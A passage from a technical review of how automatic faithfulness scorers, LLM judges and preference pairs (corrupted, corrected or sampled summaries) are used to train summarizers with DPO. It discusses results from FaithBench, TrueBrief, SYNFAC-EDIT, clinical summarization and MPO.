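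An entailment scorer can also supply the verdicts. *Faithful by Design* (2026) used one to score 1,800 clinical trial summaries written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each summary's score was the share of its sentences with an entailment probability above 0.5, with the entire trial record as the premise. Using a whole document as the premise is risky with some NLI models. When Laban and colleagues compared whole documents with single summary sentences, the model trained on MNLI reached 57.4% and the one trained with VitaminC reached 73.1%.

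If every verdict is correct, ranking by the share of supported sentences never puts an unfaithful summary above a faithful one, because only a fully faithful summary reaches 1. Ranking by average probability can put the unfaithful summary first. Suppose a faithful summary has two freely worded sentences that score 0.80 and 0.84, for an average of 0.82. A summary with five near-copied sentences at 0.99 and one invented sentence at 0.04 averages 0.83, so it becomes the chosen summary.

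LLM judges make enough errors to affect which summary is preferred. Zhang and colleagues had an annotator check 492 sentences from 100 summaries and compared the annotator's labels with the verdicts of five open models. The best model, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the annotator on 10.0% to 14.3% of the sentences, depending on the benchmark, and Llama-3.1-8B disagreed on as many as 28.6%. If a judge wrongly rejected 10% of supported sentences, independently of one another, it would accept every sentence of a faithful three-sentence summary 73% of the time, but every sentence of a faithful eight-sentence summary only 43% of the time. Longer faithful summaries would then tend to lose to shorter ones because of the judge's errors.

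**Claims, each with its own check.** A sentence can be partly right, so some methods first have an LLM break it into separate statements. The wrong-name summary is one sentence, and on a strict reading its sentence-level score is 0. Split into claims, it might look like this:

| Claim | Supported? |
|---|---|
| Brenfield has closed the Mill Road bridge | Yes |
| Repairs will take about six weeks | Yes |
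| An engineer found cracks in the supports | Yes |
| The engineer was Tom Lund | No |

The share is now 3/4, compared with 4/4 for the faithful summary. An LLM or a small model such as MiniCheck can check the claims. MiniCheck's developers trained it on errors that GPT-4 wrote for that purpose. Checking each claim shows which detail is wrong, but extracting the claims adds a step that can fail, because a claim taken out of its sentence may lose context the checker needs.

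### Agreement with people on hard summaries

The six SummaC datasets contain summaries by models from before 2021, whose errors are often easy to spot. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) is a harder test, and the first version of the set of 750 labeled summaries described earlier. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in this kind of error, marked the unsupported parts using three labels. *Unwanted* additions contradict the source or have no basis in it or in fact. *Benign* additions are absent from the source but true or reasonable, so a reader would accept them. People may disagree about *questionable* cases.

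No detector did well. The best, GPT-4-Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 57.7%, and GPT-4o had 56.3%. This is partly because the test examples were chosen using disagreements among five detectors, including GPT-4o. But MiniCheck played no role in the selection, and its best version reached only 55.0%. People also found the task hard. In the first round, when the annotators worked alone, agreement on some batches was as low as zero on a scale where 1 is perfect. After discussion, agreement reached 0.75 for telling faithful summaries from unwanted errors, but only 0.58 when the annotators also had to separate the questionable cases.

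Tamber and colleagues then compared scorers and judges on the enlarged FaithBench and three other sets of human-labeled summaries. They dropped the benign and questionable cases, which makes the test easier. They ran each method twice, once on the whole summary and once on claims that Llama-3.3-70B extracted from it. The table shows balanced accuracy in percent, first averaged over all four datasets and then for FaithBench alone.

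| Method | Average, whole summary | Average, claims | FaithBench, whole summary | FaithBench, claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore-large | 58.3 | 65.2 | 50.3 | 62.8 |
| MiniCheck (355 million parameters) | 62.5 | 68.8 | 55.0 | 61.6 |
| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 73.5 | 71.2 | 55.7 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 58.6 | 67.8 | 60.9 | 60.3 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 76.6 | 73.0 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
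| o3-mini as judge | 75.0 | 72.1 | 68.8 | 67.4 |

On average, splitting summaries into claims helped the small models and slightly hurt the large ones. The LLM judges had different prompts for claims and for whole summaries, which may have affected the comparison. Still, the results suggest that a strong judge can check several facts in one reading, while a small model needs them one at a time. All these judges date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may well do better.

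Annotated examples helped more than any change of prompt. In FaithJudge, Tamber and colleagues showed the judge the other nine FaithBench summaries of the same article, with their human annotations, before it assessed the tenth. Balanced accuracy with o3-mini rose from 68.8% to 84.0%. A majority vote among several models did not improve on o3-mini alone. The method is hard to use for labeling training data, however, because people would first have to annotate several summaries of every source, which automatic labels are supposed to make unnecessary.

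FaithJudge's results by type of error show what even a well-informed judge misses:

| Label from human annotators | Summaries | Flagged by FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 396 | 322 (81%) |
| Questionable | 67 | 38 (57%) |
| Benign | 84 | 34 (40%) |
| Faithful | 203 | 27 (13%) |

Benign additions make a summary unfaithful under the strict definition, but FaithJudge did not flag 60% of them. A developer who wants a summarizer to stay strictly within its source would have to state that rule in the prompt and check that the judge follows it. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) adds two labels for such cases, one for ambiguous sentences and one for sentences that a reader can confirm only by using outside knowledge along with the document. Annotators who used the second label had to cite a reliable external source.

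Judges do much better when the questions are narrow. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), an expert auditor labeled notes on 522 support cases with three yes/no questions, one about whether the note was true to the conversation and two about completeness. GPT-4o matched the auditor better than human annotators did on almost all measures, even though the human labels were a majority over three passes. This does not contradict the FaithBench results, because only one question tested faithfulness and the notes described a familiar kind of conversation.

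A judge's measured accuracy also depends on the dataset and sometimes on the run. *Rating Roulette* (2025) compared three LLM judges with both versions of SummaC on the SummaC datasets. Qwen 3 was the best overall but not on every dataset, and Llama 3.1's accuracy varied much more between runs than Qwen 3's or DeepSeek-R1's. If an unstable judge labels a training set, a second run would reverse some of the labels.

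All these rankings also call for caution because human labels tend to reflect how faithful a summary's sentences are on average. A method that gives little weight to a single error in a long summary can therefore agree with people more often than a stricter, more accurate one. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern within sentences, as annotators had accepted some sentences that contained an unsupported claim.

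### The right order within a pair

Balanced accuracy requires a threshold that separates faithful from unfaithful summaries, and Laban and colleagues had to choose a different one for each dataset. Preference labels don't need a threshold, because they can be based on the sign of the difference between two scores, as Ye and colleagues do. Using only the sign also lets them combine scorers with different scales.

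A scorer can classify summaries poorly and still rank them correctly within each article. Suppose it gives the faithful summary of one article 0.95 and the unfaithful one 0.80, and the corresponding summaries of a harder article 0.40 and 0.25. With a threshold of 0.5, it misclassifies half the summaries, no better than guessing, but it orders both pairs correctly. Another scorer might give 0.9 to every summary of articles on which models rarely make mistakes, and 0.2 to every summary of articles on which they often do. Its scores correlate with human labels across the whole collection, but it produces no usable pairs because it gives all summaries of the same article the same score.

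Ri and colleagues measured both properties on the task of summarizing one side of a political debate from a set of opinion pieces. To get summaries whose quality they knew in advance, they had five annotators highlight the most important excerpts in 50 source articles, and an LLM rewrote these as short key points. They then assembled summaries from correct key points and wrong ones, which they had either reversed or taken from the opposing side, producing 370 article-summary pairs. A summary's true faithfulness is the share of its key points that are correct, and its true completeness (which they call coverage) is the share of the article's key points that it includes.

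They tested each metric by its rank correlation with the true scores and by its *winrate*, the share of pairs of summaries of the same article that it put in the right order. A random choice would get 50%. For faithfulness, the results were:

| Metric | Rank correlation | Winrate |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.65 | 77% |
| UniEval (a trained evaluator of several qualities) | 0.63 | 77% |
| MiniCheck | 0.58 | 75% |
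| ROUGE-L, share of the summary's words found in the source | 0.33 | 71% |
| LLM rating from 1 to 5 (Mistral-7B) | 0.71 | 54% |
| SummaC | −0.02 | 32% |
| FineSurE | 0.08 | 22% |

The LLM rating had the highest correlation but ordered pairs hardly better than chance. Other judge models also combined high correlations with low winrates, and the gap was widest for Llama-3.3-70B, with a correlation of 0.74 and a winrate of 34%. The study's appendix gives 0.65 and 50% for Mistral-7B, so the exact values are uncertain. Ties are a likely cause, since a judge that gives two summaries the same rating has not picked the better one. Ties would also help explain winrates far below 50%, which random mistakes would rarely produce.

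SummaC and FineSurE probably scored low because of the form of the summaries. The examples that Ri and colleagues print are single sentences that join several key points. No one source sentence supports such a summary (the fusion problem again), and a verdict on one sentence can only be 0% or 100%. The low scores may therefore be a poor guide to performance on summaries with several sentences. The test also contains only artificial errors, and a reversed argument is a much bigger mistake than a wrong name. The most relevant figure here for choosing a labeler is AlignScore's 77%, which still means that it failed to order nearly one pair in four correctly.

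The LLM rating performed well, with a correlation of 0.71 and a winrate of 74%. BERTScore, a similarity measure, had a lower correlation (0.53) but a higher winrate (82%).

Ri and colleagues went on to train a summarizer with such ratings. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote several summaries of each input, and Qwen2.5-14B rated them from 1 to 5 for completeness and for faithfulness. The researchers used higher-rated summaries as the chosen examples for DPO and lower-rated ones as the rejected examples, and repeated the procedure over ten rounds. Four political science students then extracted key points from the summaries and the articles and compared them by hand.

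| | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.642 | 0.347 |
| Best of several summaries, no training | 0.673 | 0.410 |
| After DPO | 0.724 | 0.437 |

The gain in faithfulness is surprising, because on the 370 test summaries the same Qwen judge ordered only 52% of pairs correctly for faithfulness. Its 75% accuracy on completeness may be part of the explanation. After training, the average summary contained 1.72 correct key points, up from 1.34, and 0.62 unsupported ones, down from 0.77. The correct share, computed from these averages, rose from about 0.64 to 0.74, and it would have reached 0.69 even if the number of unsupported points had not changed. Roughly half of the improvement in faithfulness therefore came from including more correct key points, which the judge was good at recognizing.

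## Where do the chosen and rejected summaries come from?

If both summaries of an article are faithful, labeling one as better can't teach the model anything about faithfulness. Developers get pairs by sampling one model several times, collecting summaries from many different models, corrupting a good summary, or correcting a flawed one. Sampled summaries need a rule that turns scores into labels. With corruption and correction, the edit determines the label, because the edited version is meant to be worse or better than the original, although sometimes it isn't.

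### One model, decoded in different ways

A *decoding strategy* turns a language model's next-token probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Random sampling draws each token according to the probabilities, so the same source can give a different summary each time. Beam search tracks several candidates and produces a list of complete summaries ranked by total probability.

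Suppose that, after the words "after engineer", the summarizer gives "Janet" a probability of 0.6 and "Tom" 0.3. Greedy decoding writes "Janet", and random sampling writes "Tom" about three times in ten. Beam search might rank the sentence with Janet Pell first and the one with Tom Lund second. They would make a good training pair, because they differ only in the name and the rejected one contains a mistake the model is likely to make. But the second candidate could just as easily differ only in saying "roughly six weeks" instead of "about six weeks", and then neither summary would contain an error.

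Ye and colleagues measured how faithful each strategy's summaries are. The table gives average AlignScore on XSum:

| Model | Beam search, top summary | Beam search, second summary | Greedy | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART (406 million parameters) | 61.9 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 19.2 |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 59.7 | 58.3 | 50.5 | 17.4 |
| Llama-3.2 (3 billion) | 86.1 | 85.3 | 83.6 | 67.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled version (7 billion) | 82.5 | 82.4 | 80.5 | 60.2 |

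Random sampling lowers faithfulness a lot, so a beam-search summary and a random sample usually differ greatly in faithfulness. They also differ in wording and content, and DPO learns those differences too. The top two beam-search summaries are almost equally faithful on average, so a scorer is needed to tell which one is better for a particular article. Choi and colleagues use no scorer in model-based preference optimization (MPO) and always take the beam-search summary as the chosen one. The two groups disagree about how alike the summaries in a pair should be.

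Sampling both summaries from one model takes little compute and requires only source documents, but as the model improves, fewer pairs contain one faithful and one unfaithful summary. Suppose a summarizer writes a faithful summary 95% of the time and its errors fall at random. If it writes two summaries for each of 10,000 articles, about 950 articles will have one faithful and one unfaithful summary, and about 9,000 will have two faithful ones.

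### Many different summarizers

A developer can get more varied summaries by having several models summarize the same source. Song and colleagues did this with 13 models, from older ones such as BART to GPT-4-turbo, and collected 182,000 summaries of 14,000 documents. Weak models make plenty of errors, while strong ones produce good summaries that the model in training might not write on its own.

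DPO may just learn to tell which model wrote a summary. Three of the 13 models, BART, Pegasus and Flan-T5, were older and smaller than the rest. When an LLM judge rated whole summaries from 1 to 5 on three qualities, these three models wrote 81.2% of the rejected summaries and only 5.1% of the chosen ones. A model trained on such pairs can lower its loss by avoiding the style of older summarizers, a style it probably never used anyway. When the judge instead checked individual sentences and key facts, the three models wrote 30.9% of the rejected summaries and 19.3% of the chosen ones, so style was a much weaker clue to which summary was rejected.

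Another model's mistakes may also be the wrong ones to train on. If the summarizer would never invent a cause for the cracks, lowering the probability of a sentence that does so changes little, and the data may not include the errors it does make, such as mixing up names.

### Turning scores into labels

Song and colleagues use a *threshold-and-gap rule*. A summary can be the chosen one if it scores at least 80%, and another summary of the same source can be the rejected one if it scores at least 20 percentage points lower. Take three summaries of one article, each six sentences long, of which the source supports six, five and three sentences. They score 100, 83 and 50:

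| Comparison | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 83 | 17 points | No pair |
| 100 and 50 | 50 points | Pair |
| 83 and 50 | 33 points | Pair |

Three summaries therefore yield two pairs. If the best summary had scored 75, they would yield none. The threshold keeps DPO from promoting a bad summary just because another is worse, and the gap removes pairs whose order a small scoring error could reverse.

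But the rule does not guarantee that the chosen summary is faithful. The summary that scores 83 has an unsupported sentence, but it is chosen in one of the two pairs, so DPO raises its probability. The rule also discards the comparison of 100 with 83, where the summaries differ in faithfulness only by that sentence. Song and colleagues normally apply the rule to the average of three scores, for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness. A summary that scores 70% for faithfulness, 90% for completeness and 80% for conciseness averages 80% and qualifies.

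The agreement filter of Ye and colleagues has no threshold and no minimum gap, because it uses only the sign of each scorer's difference. Suppose an entailment scorer and a similarity scorer assess two pairs for the bridge item:

| Pair | Entailment scorer | Similarity scorer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful summary and unsupported cause | 0.93 and 0.10 | 0.88 and 0.81 | Keep |
| Faithful summary and wrong name | 0.93 and 0.04 | 0.88 and 0.89 | Drop |

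Both scorers rank the faithful summary above the one with the lorries, so the filter keeps that pair. They disagree on the wrong-name pair, so the filter drops it, even though the pair is good and the entailment scorer ranked it correctly.

Keeping only the pairs that both scorers order the same way leaves fewer pairs but more reliable labels. If each scorer orders 75% of pairs correctly and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 62.5% of the pairs and are right on 90% of those. If they always make the same mistakes, the filter removes nothing and accuracy stays at 75%, so it makes sense that Ye and colleagues combine two scorers of different kinds.

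The filter is less effective at removing pairs with no real difference in faithfulness. Two scores are almost never exactly equal, so the sign rule also labels the roughly 9,000 articles in the earlier example where both summaries are faithful. If the scorers' small differences on these pairs were unrelated, about half the pairs would pass the filter. These would outnumber the pairs with a real difference by more than four to one, and their labels would reflect incidental differences in wording. Requiring a minimum gap between the two summaries' scores would remove most of them, and a developer could easily apply both rules.

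### Corrupting a good summary

Corruption turns the problem around. The developer starts with a summary that is presumably faithful, such as the one supplied with the dataset, and puts errors into a copy. The original becomes the chosen summary and the copy the rejected one. Lakara and colleagues built TrueBrief at the bank JPMorgan Chase around this idea, for models small enough to run locally. It makes a rejected summary as follows:

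1. A standard language-processing library, spaCy, finds the named entities in the good summary, such as people, places and dates.
2. An LLM suggests "a close but different value" for each one, and the program swaps some or all of them.
3. Llama-3.1-8B rewrites between one sentence and all of them. Its prompt tells it to keep the meaning but invites it to add "relevant details or insights".

For the bridge item, the result might be "Brenfield has closed the Mill Road bridge for about eight weeks of repairs after engineer Janet Bell found cracks in its supports, which years of heavy traffic had worsened." The sentence keeps its structure and tone, but two facts are wrong and one is new.

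The rewriting prompt contains the sentence but not the article, so Llama can't know which details the source lacks, and an addition could happen to be correct. Lakara and colleagues call the entity swaps intrinsic errors, but the new values don't have to come from the source, although the definition by Maynez and colleagues requires this. The name "Janet Bell", for example, never appears in the article. Confusing Janet Pell with Tom Lund is a more natural mistake for a summarizer, but this procedure would rarely produce it. That could matter, since FactCC learned artificial errors better than real ones.

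Lakara and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes. Their faithfulness score is the share of a summary's claims that GPT-4o judged to be supported. They tested it on summaries that people had already labeled, and those without errors averaged 0.97, while those with errors averaged 0.81.

| Model size (parameters) | Base model | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
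| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

DPO helps the smallest model most, and from 3 billion parameters upward it adds nothing to SFT. At 0.5 billion, GPT-4o's completeness rating also rose slightly, from 2.57 to 2.66 out of 5, so the gain did not come from leaving things out. However, the appendix gives the same DPO score a standard deviation of 0.04 and lists the base and SFT models at 0.74 and 0.75, so the advantage over SFT is only between 0.02 and 0.04, no larger than that standard deviation.

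The larger models may have had few errors left to remove, or Llama-3.1-8B's artificial errors may have been too obvious to teach them anything. Lakara and colleagues suspect that a larger model would have produced better training data, but they lacked the computing resources to use one.

They also varied the kind of corruption, using the 0.5-billion model:

| Errors in the rejected summaries | Faithfulness |
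|---|---|
| None | 0.73 |
| Swapped entities | 0.71 |
| Swapped entities, additions in one sentence | 0.77 |
| Swapped entities, additions in half or more of the sentences | 0.71 |
| Swapped entities, both levels of additions | 0.74 |

Swapped entities helped only when one sentence also contained invented material. Heavier rewriting removed the benefit, and Lakara and colleagues think the model then learned style instead of faithfulness. This explanation is plausible, but all five scores are within 0.06 of one another, so the order could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

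The same doubt applies to their conclusion that "less is more", meaning that one rejected summary works better than three. For the 0.5-billion-parameter model, plain DPO reached 0.77, Add-DPO 0.74 and PL-DPO 0.73. They also tested Sep-DPO, which keeps the ordinary DPO loss but turns each rejected summary into a separate pair, tripling the data. Sep-DPO reached 0.74. Lakara and colleagues think that several rejected summaries add noise and blur the distinction the model should learn.

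A simpler explanation may be that the results depended on how heavily the rejected summaries were rewritten, rather than on how many there were. The three rejected summaries had additions in one sentence, in half of the sentences and in all of them, so using more rejected summaries also meant using more heavily rewritten ones, which had performed poorly by themselves. The Sep-DPO result fits this explanation, because Sep-DPO used the same loss as plain DPO and changed only the data. Testing whether the number matters would require several rejected summaries that are all lightly corrupted.

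TrueBrief also includes a detector that looks for errors using the summarizer's internal signals, such as how much it attends to the source while writing. A good detector could label pairs without an outside scorer, but this one is not accurate enough. On summaries by other models, about two-thirds of those it flagged were faithful. It appeared to do better on the 0.5-billion-parameter model's own summaries, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of errors found). But 76 of the 100 test summaries counted as unfaithful, so flagging all 100 would have scored 0.86.

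### LLM edits in both directions

In medicine, the people qualified to label summaries are expensive, and privacy rules make it hard to share the corrections that doctors make in their daily work. In *SYNFAC-EDIT*, Mishra, Yao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 imitate such corrections. The models they trained, GPT-2 and Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, are long out of date, but the study is still useful because it tested both corruption and correction on the same data.

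The task was to write a patient's discharge instructions from a hospital note. The notes came from MIMIC-III, a public collection of anonymized hospital records, with 5,000 for training and 128 for testing. To corrupt a reference summary, GPT received it with the note, listed edits meant to make it worse, and applied them. To correct a summary written by a small fine-tuned model, GPT followed the same steps with edits meant to improve it. Every edit had to add or omit something, and the edited summary could be at most five words longer than the original.

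In this study's unusual definition of an error, a corrupting edit either omits something that diagnosis or treatment requires, or adds something from the note that they do not require. In one printed example, GPT-4 removed "shortness of breath" and "palpitations" from a list of symptoms for which the patient should seek help at once. The omission is dangerous, but the summary is no less faithful, because everything left in the list has as much support as before. The reference, which is the chosen summary, mentions a note excusing the patient from work, but the printed hospital course does not. DPO therefore raises the probability of a summary that contains an unsupported statement.

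A doctor and two medical students checked the edits for ten summaries. The table shows their verdicts on GPT-4's work:

| | Corruption | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Edits with the intended effect | 54% | 43% |
| Omissions with the intended effect | 72% | 12% |
| Additions with the intended effect | 35% | 52% |
| Experts preferred the edited summary | 7% | 27% |

Corruption worked as a source of labels, since the experts almost always preferred the reference. Correction did not work, because they preferred the corrected summary only 27% of the time, so the automatic label was wrong more often than right. The exact figure means little, given only ten summaries and limited agreement among the experts on this question, but it is far too low for training labels. GPT-4 was good at omitting and adding important facts but poor at finding material to remove, and faithfulness depends mostly on removal.

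An earlier version of the study had a similar result. In *Synthetic Imitation Edit Feedback for Factual Alignment in Clinical Summarization*, Mishra, Yao and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT corrupt reference summaries. Two medical students judged 39% of all the edits to be harmful omissions and none to be harmful additions.

The table below shows the training results for GPT-4's edits. GPT-4 rated factuality from 1 to 10, and the term score measures how well the medical terms in a summary match those in the reference. For the last column, two medical students reviewed 50 summaries and picked the more accurate of two each time, with no ties allowed.

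| Model and training | Factuality rating | Term score | Wins against SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SFT | 3.96 | 31.83 | |
| GPT-2, DPO on corrupted pairs | 4.42 | 34.76 | 78% |
| GPT-2, DPO on corrected pairs | 4.34 | 33.64 | 72% |
| Llama 2, SFT | 6.48 | 35.47 | |
| Llama 2, DPO on corrupted pairs | 6.71 | 36.82 | 60% |
| Llama 2, DPO on corrected pairs | not given | 32.95 | not given |

Both kinds of pairs helped GPT-2, but corruption helped Llama 2 only a little, and a 60% win rate is weak evidence. If that means 30 wins in 50 comparisons, chance alone would produce a result at least as good about one time in ten. The rating prompt also penalizes missing facts, so a higher rating could reflect completeness as much as faithfulness.

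Llama 2 did worse after training on corrected pairs than after SFT. Mishra and colleagues suggest that corrections to a small model's summaries are too simple to teach a larger model anything, but that would explain a lack of improvement better than a decline. The decline more likely happened because the chosen summaries were slightly edited versions of a weak model's work, and Llama 2 could already write better ones. Training toward them would lower the quality of its summaries even if every correction were right.

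The size of the edits mattered too. GPT-4's corrupted summaries stayed closer to the originals, with a ROUGE-L overlap of 0.84 against 0.52 for GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was trained on these pairs with SALT, a loss that compares the two summaries token by token and lowers the probability of only the tokens unique to the rejected one. With GPT-4's pairs, the students preferred the SALT model's summaries to those of SFT in 74% of comparisons. With GPT-3.5's pairs, the figure was 56%, probably because the two versions were hard to align.

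### Correcting a summary with a detector

Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, avoid two of these problems. The flawed summary comes from the model in training, and a separate detector tells it what to fix. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model summarizes a patient's hospital stay in plain language.
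2. A detector marks the parts of the summary that the record does not support.
3. The model rewrites the summary with those marks in view, and the detector checks it again. This continues until the detector finds nothing or the process reaches a fixed number of rounds.
4. The rewrite becomes the chosen summary and the first draft the rejected one, and DPO trains on these pairs.

They tried two detectors. MedCAT links medical terms in the record and the summary to a standard vocabulary and flags mismatches. The other is an LLM whose prompt follows medical annotation guidelines. The notes came from MIMIC-IV, a newer collection similar to MIMIC-III.

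The main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Two clinicians, who did not know which system wrote each summary, marked every unsupported or contradicted detail and then settled their disagreements. Two clinicians also rated four qualities, with higher scores being better.

| System | Errors | Consistency | Coherence | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompt only | 36 | 3.55 | 4.73 | 4.73 | 4.08 |
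| Llama, prompt only | 29 | 4.08 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 3.23 |
| Llama, SFT | 57 | 3.03 | 4.43 | 4.53 | 3.03 |
| Llama, rewriting without DPO | 22 | 4.13 | 4.48 | 4.53 | 3.95 |
| Llama, DPO on the rewrites | 15 | 4.40 | 4.28 | 4.05 | 3.90 |

SFT on summaries written by clinicians nearly doubled the errors. Clinicians use information beyond the hospital course to write discharge instructions, so the references contain details the model cannot find in its source. XSum's introductory sentences cause the same problem. DPO on the rewrites halved the errors and kept fluency at the original model's level. It also outperformed rewriting at inference time, and it needs no detector after training.

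Some of the improvement may have come from added content. The rewriting prompt also includes an instruction to add missing important facts, so the chosen summaries should be more complete as well as more faithful. The relevance rating rose from 3.23 to 3.90.

Rewriting reduced errors only when the model had a detector. Without one, clinicians counted 31 errors in the revised summaries, slightly more than in the unrevised ones. They counted 25 when the detector was MedCAT and 22 when it was a prompted LLM. An unguided rewrite would therefore have been a poor choice for the chosen summary. Even with a detector, the method depends on each rewrite being better than the draft, and some will not be. An easy safeguard would be to score both versions with an independent scorer and drop the pairs where the rewrite scores lower.

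The kinds of errors that remained are revealing:

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Unsupported details | Contradictions of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 21 | 8 |
| Rewriting with MedCAT | 24 | 1 |
| DPO on rewrites made with MedCAT | 7 | 8 |

DPO removed two thirds of the unsupported details but none of the contradictions. Rewriting with MedCAT cut the contradictions to one but left more unsupported details than before. The difference is odd, because the DPO model learned from rewrites of this kind. Perhaps it learned to add less in general, which wouldn't stop it from misreading facts. The numbers are small, though, and a few more or fewer errors would change the comparison.

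Results for two smaller models are consistent with the gain but are weaker evidence, because only one clinician counted the errors and an LLM judge replaced the clinicians' ratings. Errors fell from 26 to 13 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 15 to 13 for Gemma-3-4B-IT. Gemma started with the fewest errors, and its change is too small to distinguish from chance.

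## What does training on automatic scores do for news and Reddit summaries?

Most tests of this training use the news articles in XSum and the Reddit posts in TL;DR. Both require very short summaries, so one wrong detail can spoil a whole summary. DPO might improve a summarizer even if nobody scored the pairs, so measuring the scorers' contribution requires a comparison without them. Choi and colleagues provide that comparison with their 2024 method, model-based preference optimization (MPO).

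### Training without a scorer

Choi and colleagues kept automatic scores out of the training data because of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. MPO always marks the beam-search summary as chosen and a random sample as rejected. They used AlignScore only for the final test.

Choi and colleagues started from SFT versions of GPT-J, Mistral-7B and Llama 2 7B. They then trained them with DPO for one pass over about 6,450 Reddit posts or 11,300 news articles, with one pair per source. For GPT-J, the rejected samples were hardly summaries at all because they were drawn at a temperature of 5, which makes a word that was 100,000 times as likely as another only 10 times as likely. These samples averaged 24.66 on AlignScore, compared with 89.19 for the beam-search summaries.

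| Model | TL;DR, SFT | TL;DR, MPO | XSum, SFT | XSum, MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 89.21 | 91.61 | 64.01 | 65.26 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.85 | 92.12 | 66.31 | 68.58 |
| Llama 2 | 84.92 | 85.33 | 65.80 | 67.31 |

AlignScore rose in all six cases, by 0.4 to 4.3 points. The gains are small, and each comes from a single run. Simpler training sometimes scored higher. Further SFT on reference summaries brought Llama 2 to 87.93 on TL;DR, and fine-tuning on only the beam-search summaries, without the rejected ones, brought GPT-J to 66.42 on XSum.

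Reversing the labels had surprisingly little effect. When Choi and colleagues did this for GPT-J on TL;DR, making the random sample the chosen summary, AlignScore was 87.59, 1.6 points below the SFT model. This is probably because the random samples are gibberish, which starts out so improbable that beam search will never write it even after training raises its probability many times over. Lowering the probability of gibberish probably also teaches the model little about names and dates.

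Training on harder pairs, with greedy summaries as the rejected ones, failed badly. GPT-J's AlignScore fell to 51.96. Its ROUGE-L, which here measures word overlap with the reference summaries, fell from 26.74 to 0.87, which means the model had practically stopped writing summaries. Choi and colleagues thought the similarity of the two outputs in each pair had confused the model.

They also ran MPO for three rounds, each time taking the chosen summaries from the newly trained model. Faithfulness kept improving, but the summaries copied more and more of the post. In one example, a Reddit user asks what it takes to become a doctor. The SFT model's summary said that the user wanted to become an anesthesiologist but was unsure whether they were on the right path. After the third round, the summary opened with the post's title, word for word. An entailment scorer would rate the copied title as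 faithful, although copying it is a poor way to summarize.

To see whether AlignScore agrees with people, Choi and colleagues compared MPO with a model trained by DPO on human preferences. They picked 100 Reddit posts where one model's summary scored above 50 and the other's 50 or lower, with each model ahead on half of them. Ten students each compared the summaries for ten posts, and in 69 of the 100 cases they preferred the one with the higher AlignScore. This is decent support for AlignScore when the gap is large, but it doesn't show whether people would agree with the metric on differences of two or three points. The students were also asked which summary better covered the most important points, so the comparison did not measure faithfulness directly.

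A separate question asked the students which summary was inconsistent with the post. They named only MPO's summary in 29 cases, only the other model's in 36, both in 25 and neither in 10. Choi and colleagues take this to confirm that MPO is more faithful, but a split of 36 to 29 could easily be due to chance. The sample also can't show which model is more faithful on ordinary posts, because Choi and colleagues deliberately included equal numbers of wins for each model.

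### Two cheap scorers and four models

Ye and colleagues returned to automatic scorers, labeling pairs of closely worded summaries with the similarity measure SBERTScore and the entailment scorer SummaC-Conv, then applying the agreement filter. For each model they built two sets of pairs, one from the top two beam-search summaries and the other from the top beam-search summary paired with the greedy one. They trained all of BART's weights, but for the three larger models they trained only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the original ones.

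This table gives AlignScore before and after training:

| Model | XSum, before | XSum, after | TL;DR, before | TL;DR, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 | 86.6 | 84.9 | 94.2 |
| GPT-J | 59.7 | 75.8 | 89.6 | 93.8 |
| Llama-3.2 | 86.1 | 88.7 | 91.4 | 93.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 82.5 | 83.2 | 89.1 | 90.9 |

The "after" columns show results from whichever set of pairs worked better, which slightly overstates the method's gains. The two sets differ most for GPT-J on XSum, where the other set gave 70.9. But both sets improved on the starting point for every model and dataset, so picking the better one does not explain the gain. In contrast, reinforcement learning on human preferences lowered AlignScore by 1.2 to 11.8 points for all three models that Ye and colleagues tested with it on TL;DR.

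BART gained 24.7 points on XSum, while DeepSeek gained 0.7. Much of this gap probably comes from the reference summaries. BART and GPT-J had learned to summarize from XSum's references, most of which contain details that the article lacks. Llama and DeepSeek received only a prompt, so they didn't learn from XSum to add such details, and they started more than 20 points higher. If this explanation is right, the training mostly corrected a problem that SFT had caused. It still made a model with 406 million parameters about as faithful as much larger ones, at least by this measure, which is useful where computing power is scarce.

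Ye and colleagues offer another explanation for DeepSeek's small gain. The model writes out its reasoning before the summary, and the scorers check only the summary, so the labels don't reflect mistakes in the reasoning. This may explain part of the result, but Llama doesn't reason first and gained only slightly more.

Using different metrics for labeling and testing guards against mistaking a model that exploits the labeling metrics for a more faithful one. Scores on FactCC, the other test metric for faithfulness, also rose in all eight cases, for example from 62.4 to 80.6 for GPT-J on XSum. But the labeling and test metrics are not fully independent, because AlignScore and SummaC-Conv work in similar ways and SummaC-Conv's weights were learned from FactCC's artificial examples. A summarizer that exploited a weakness shared by entailment scorers, such as their high scores for copied text,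 would do well in both training and testing.

ROUGE-L fell in all eight cases, by 0.5 to 4.5 points. On XSum, a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a worse summary, since leaving out an unsupported first name that appears in the reference also lowers ROUGE-L.

### What the second scorer and the filter add
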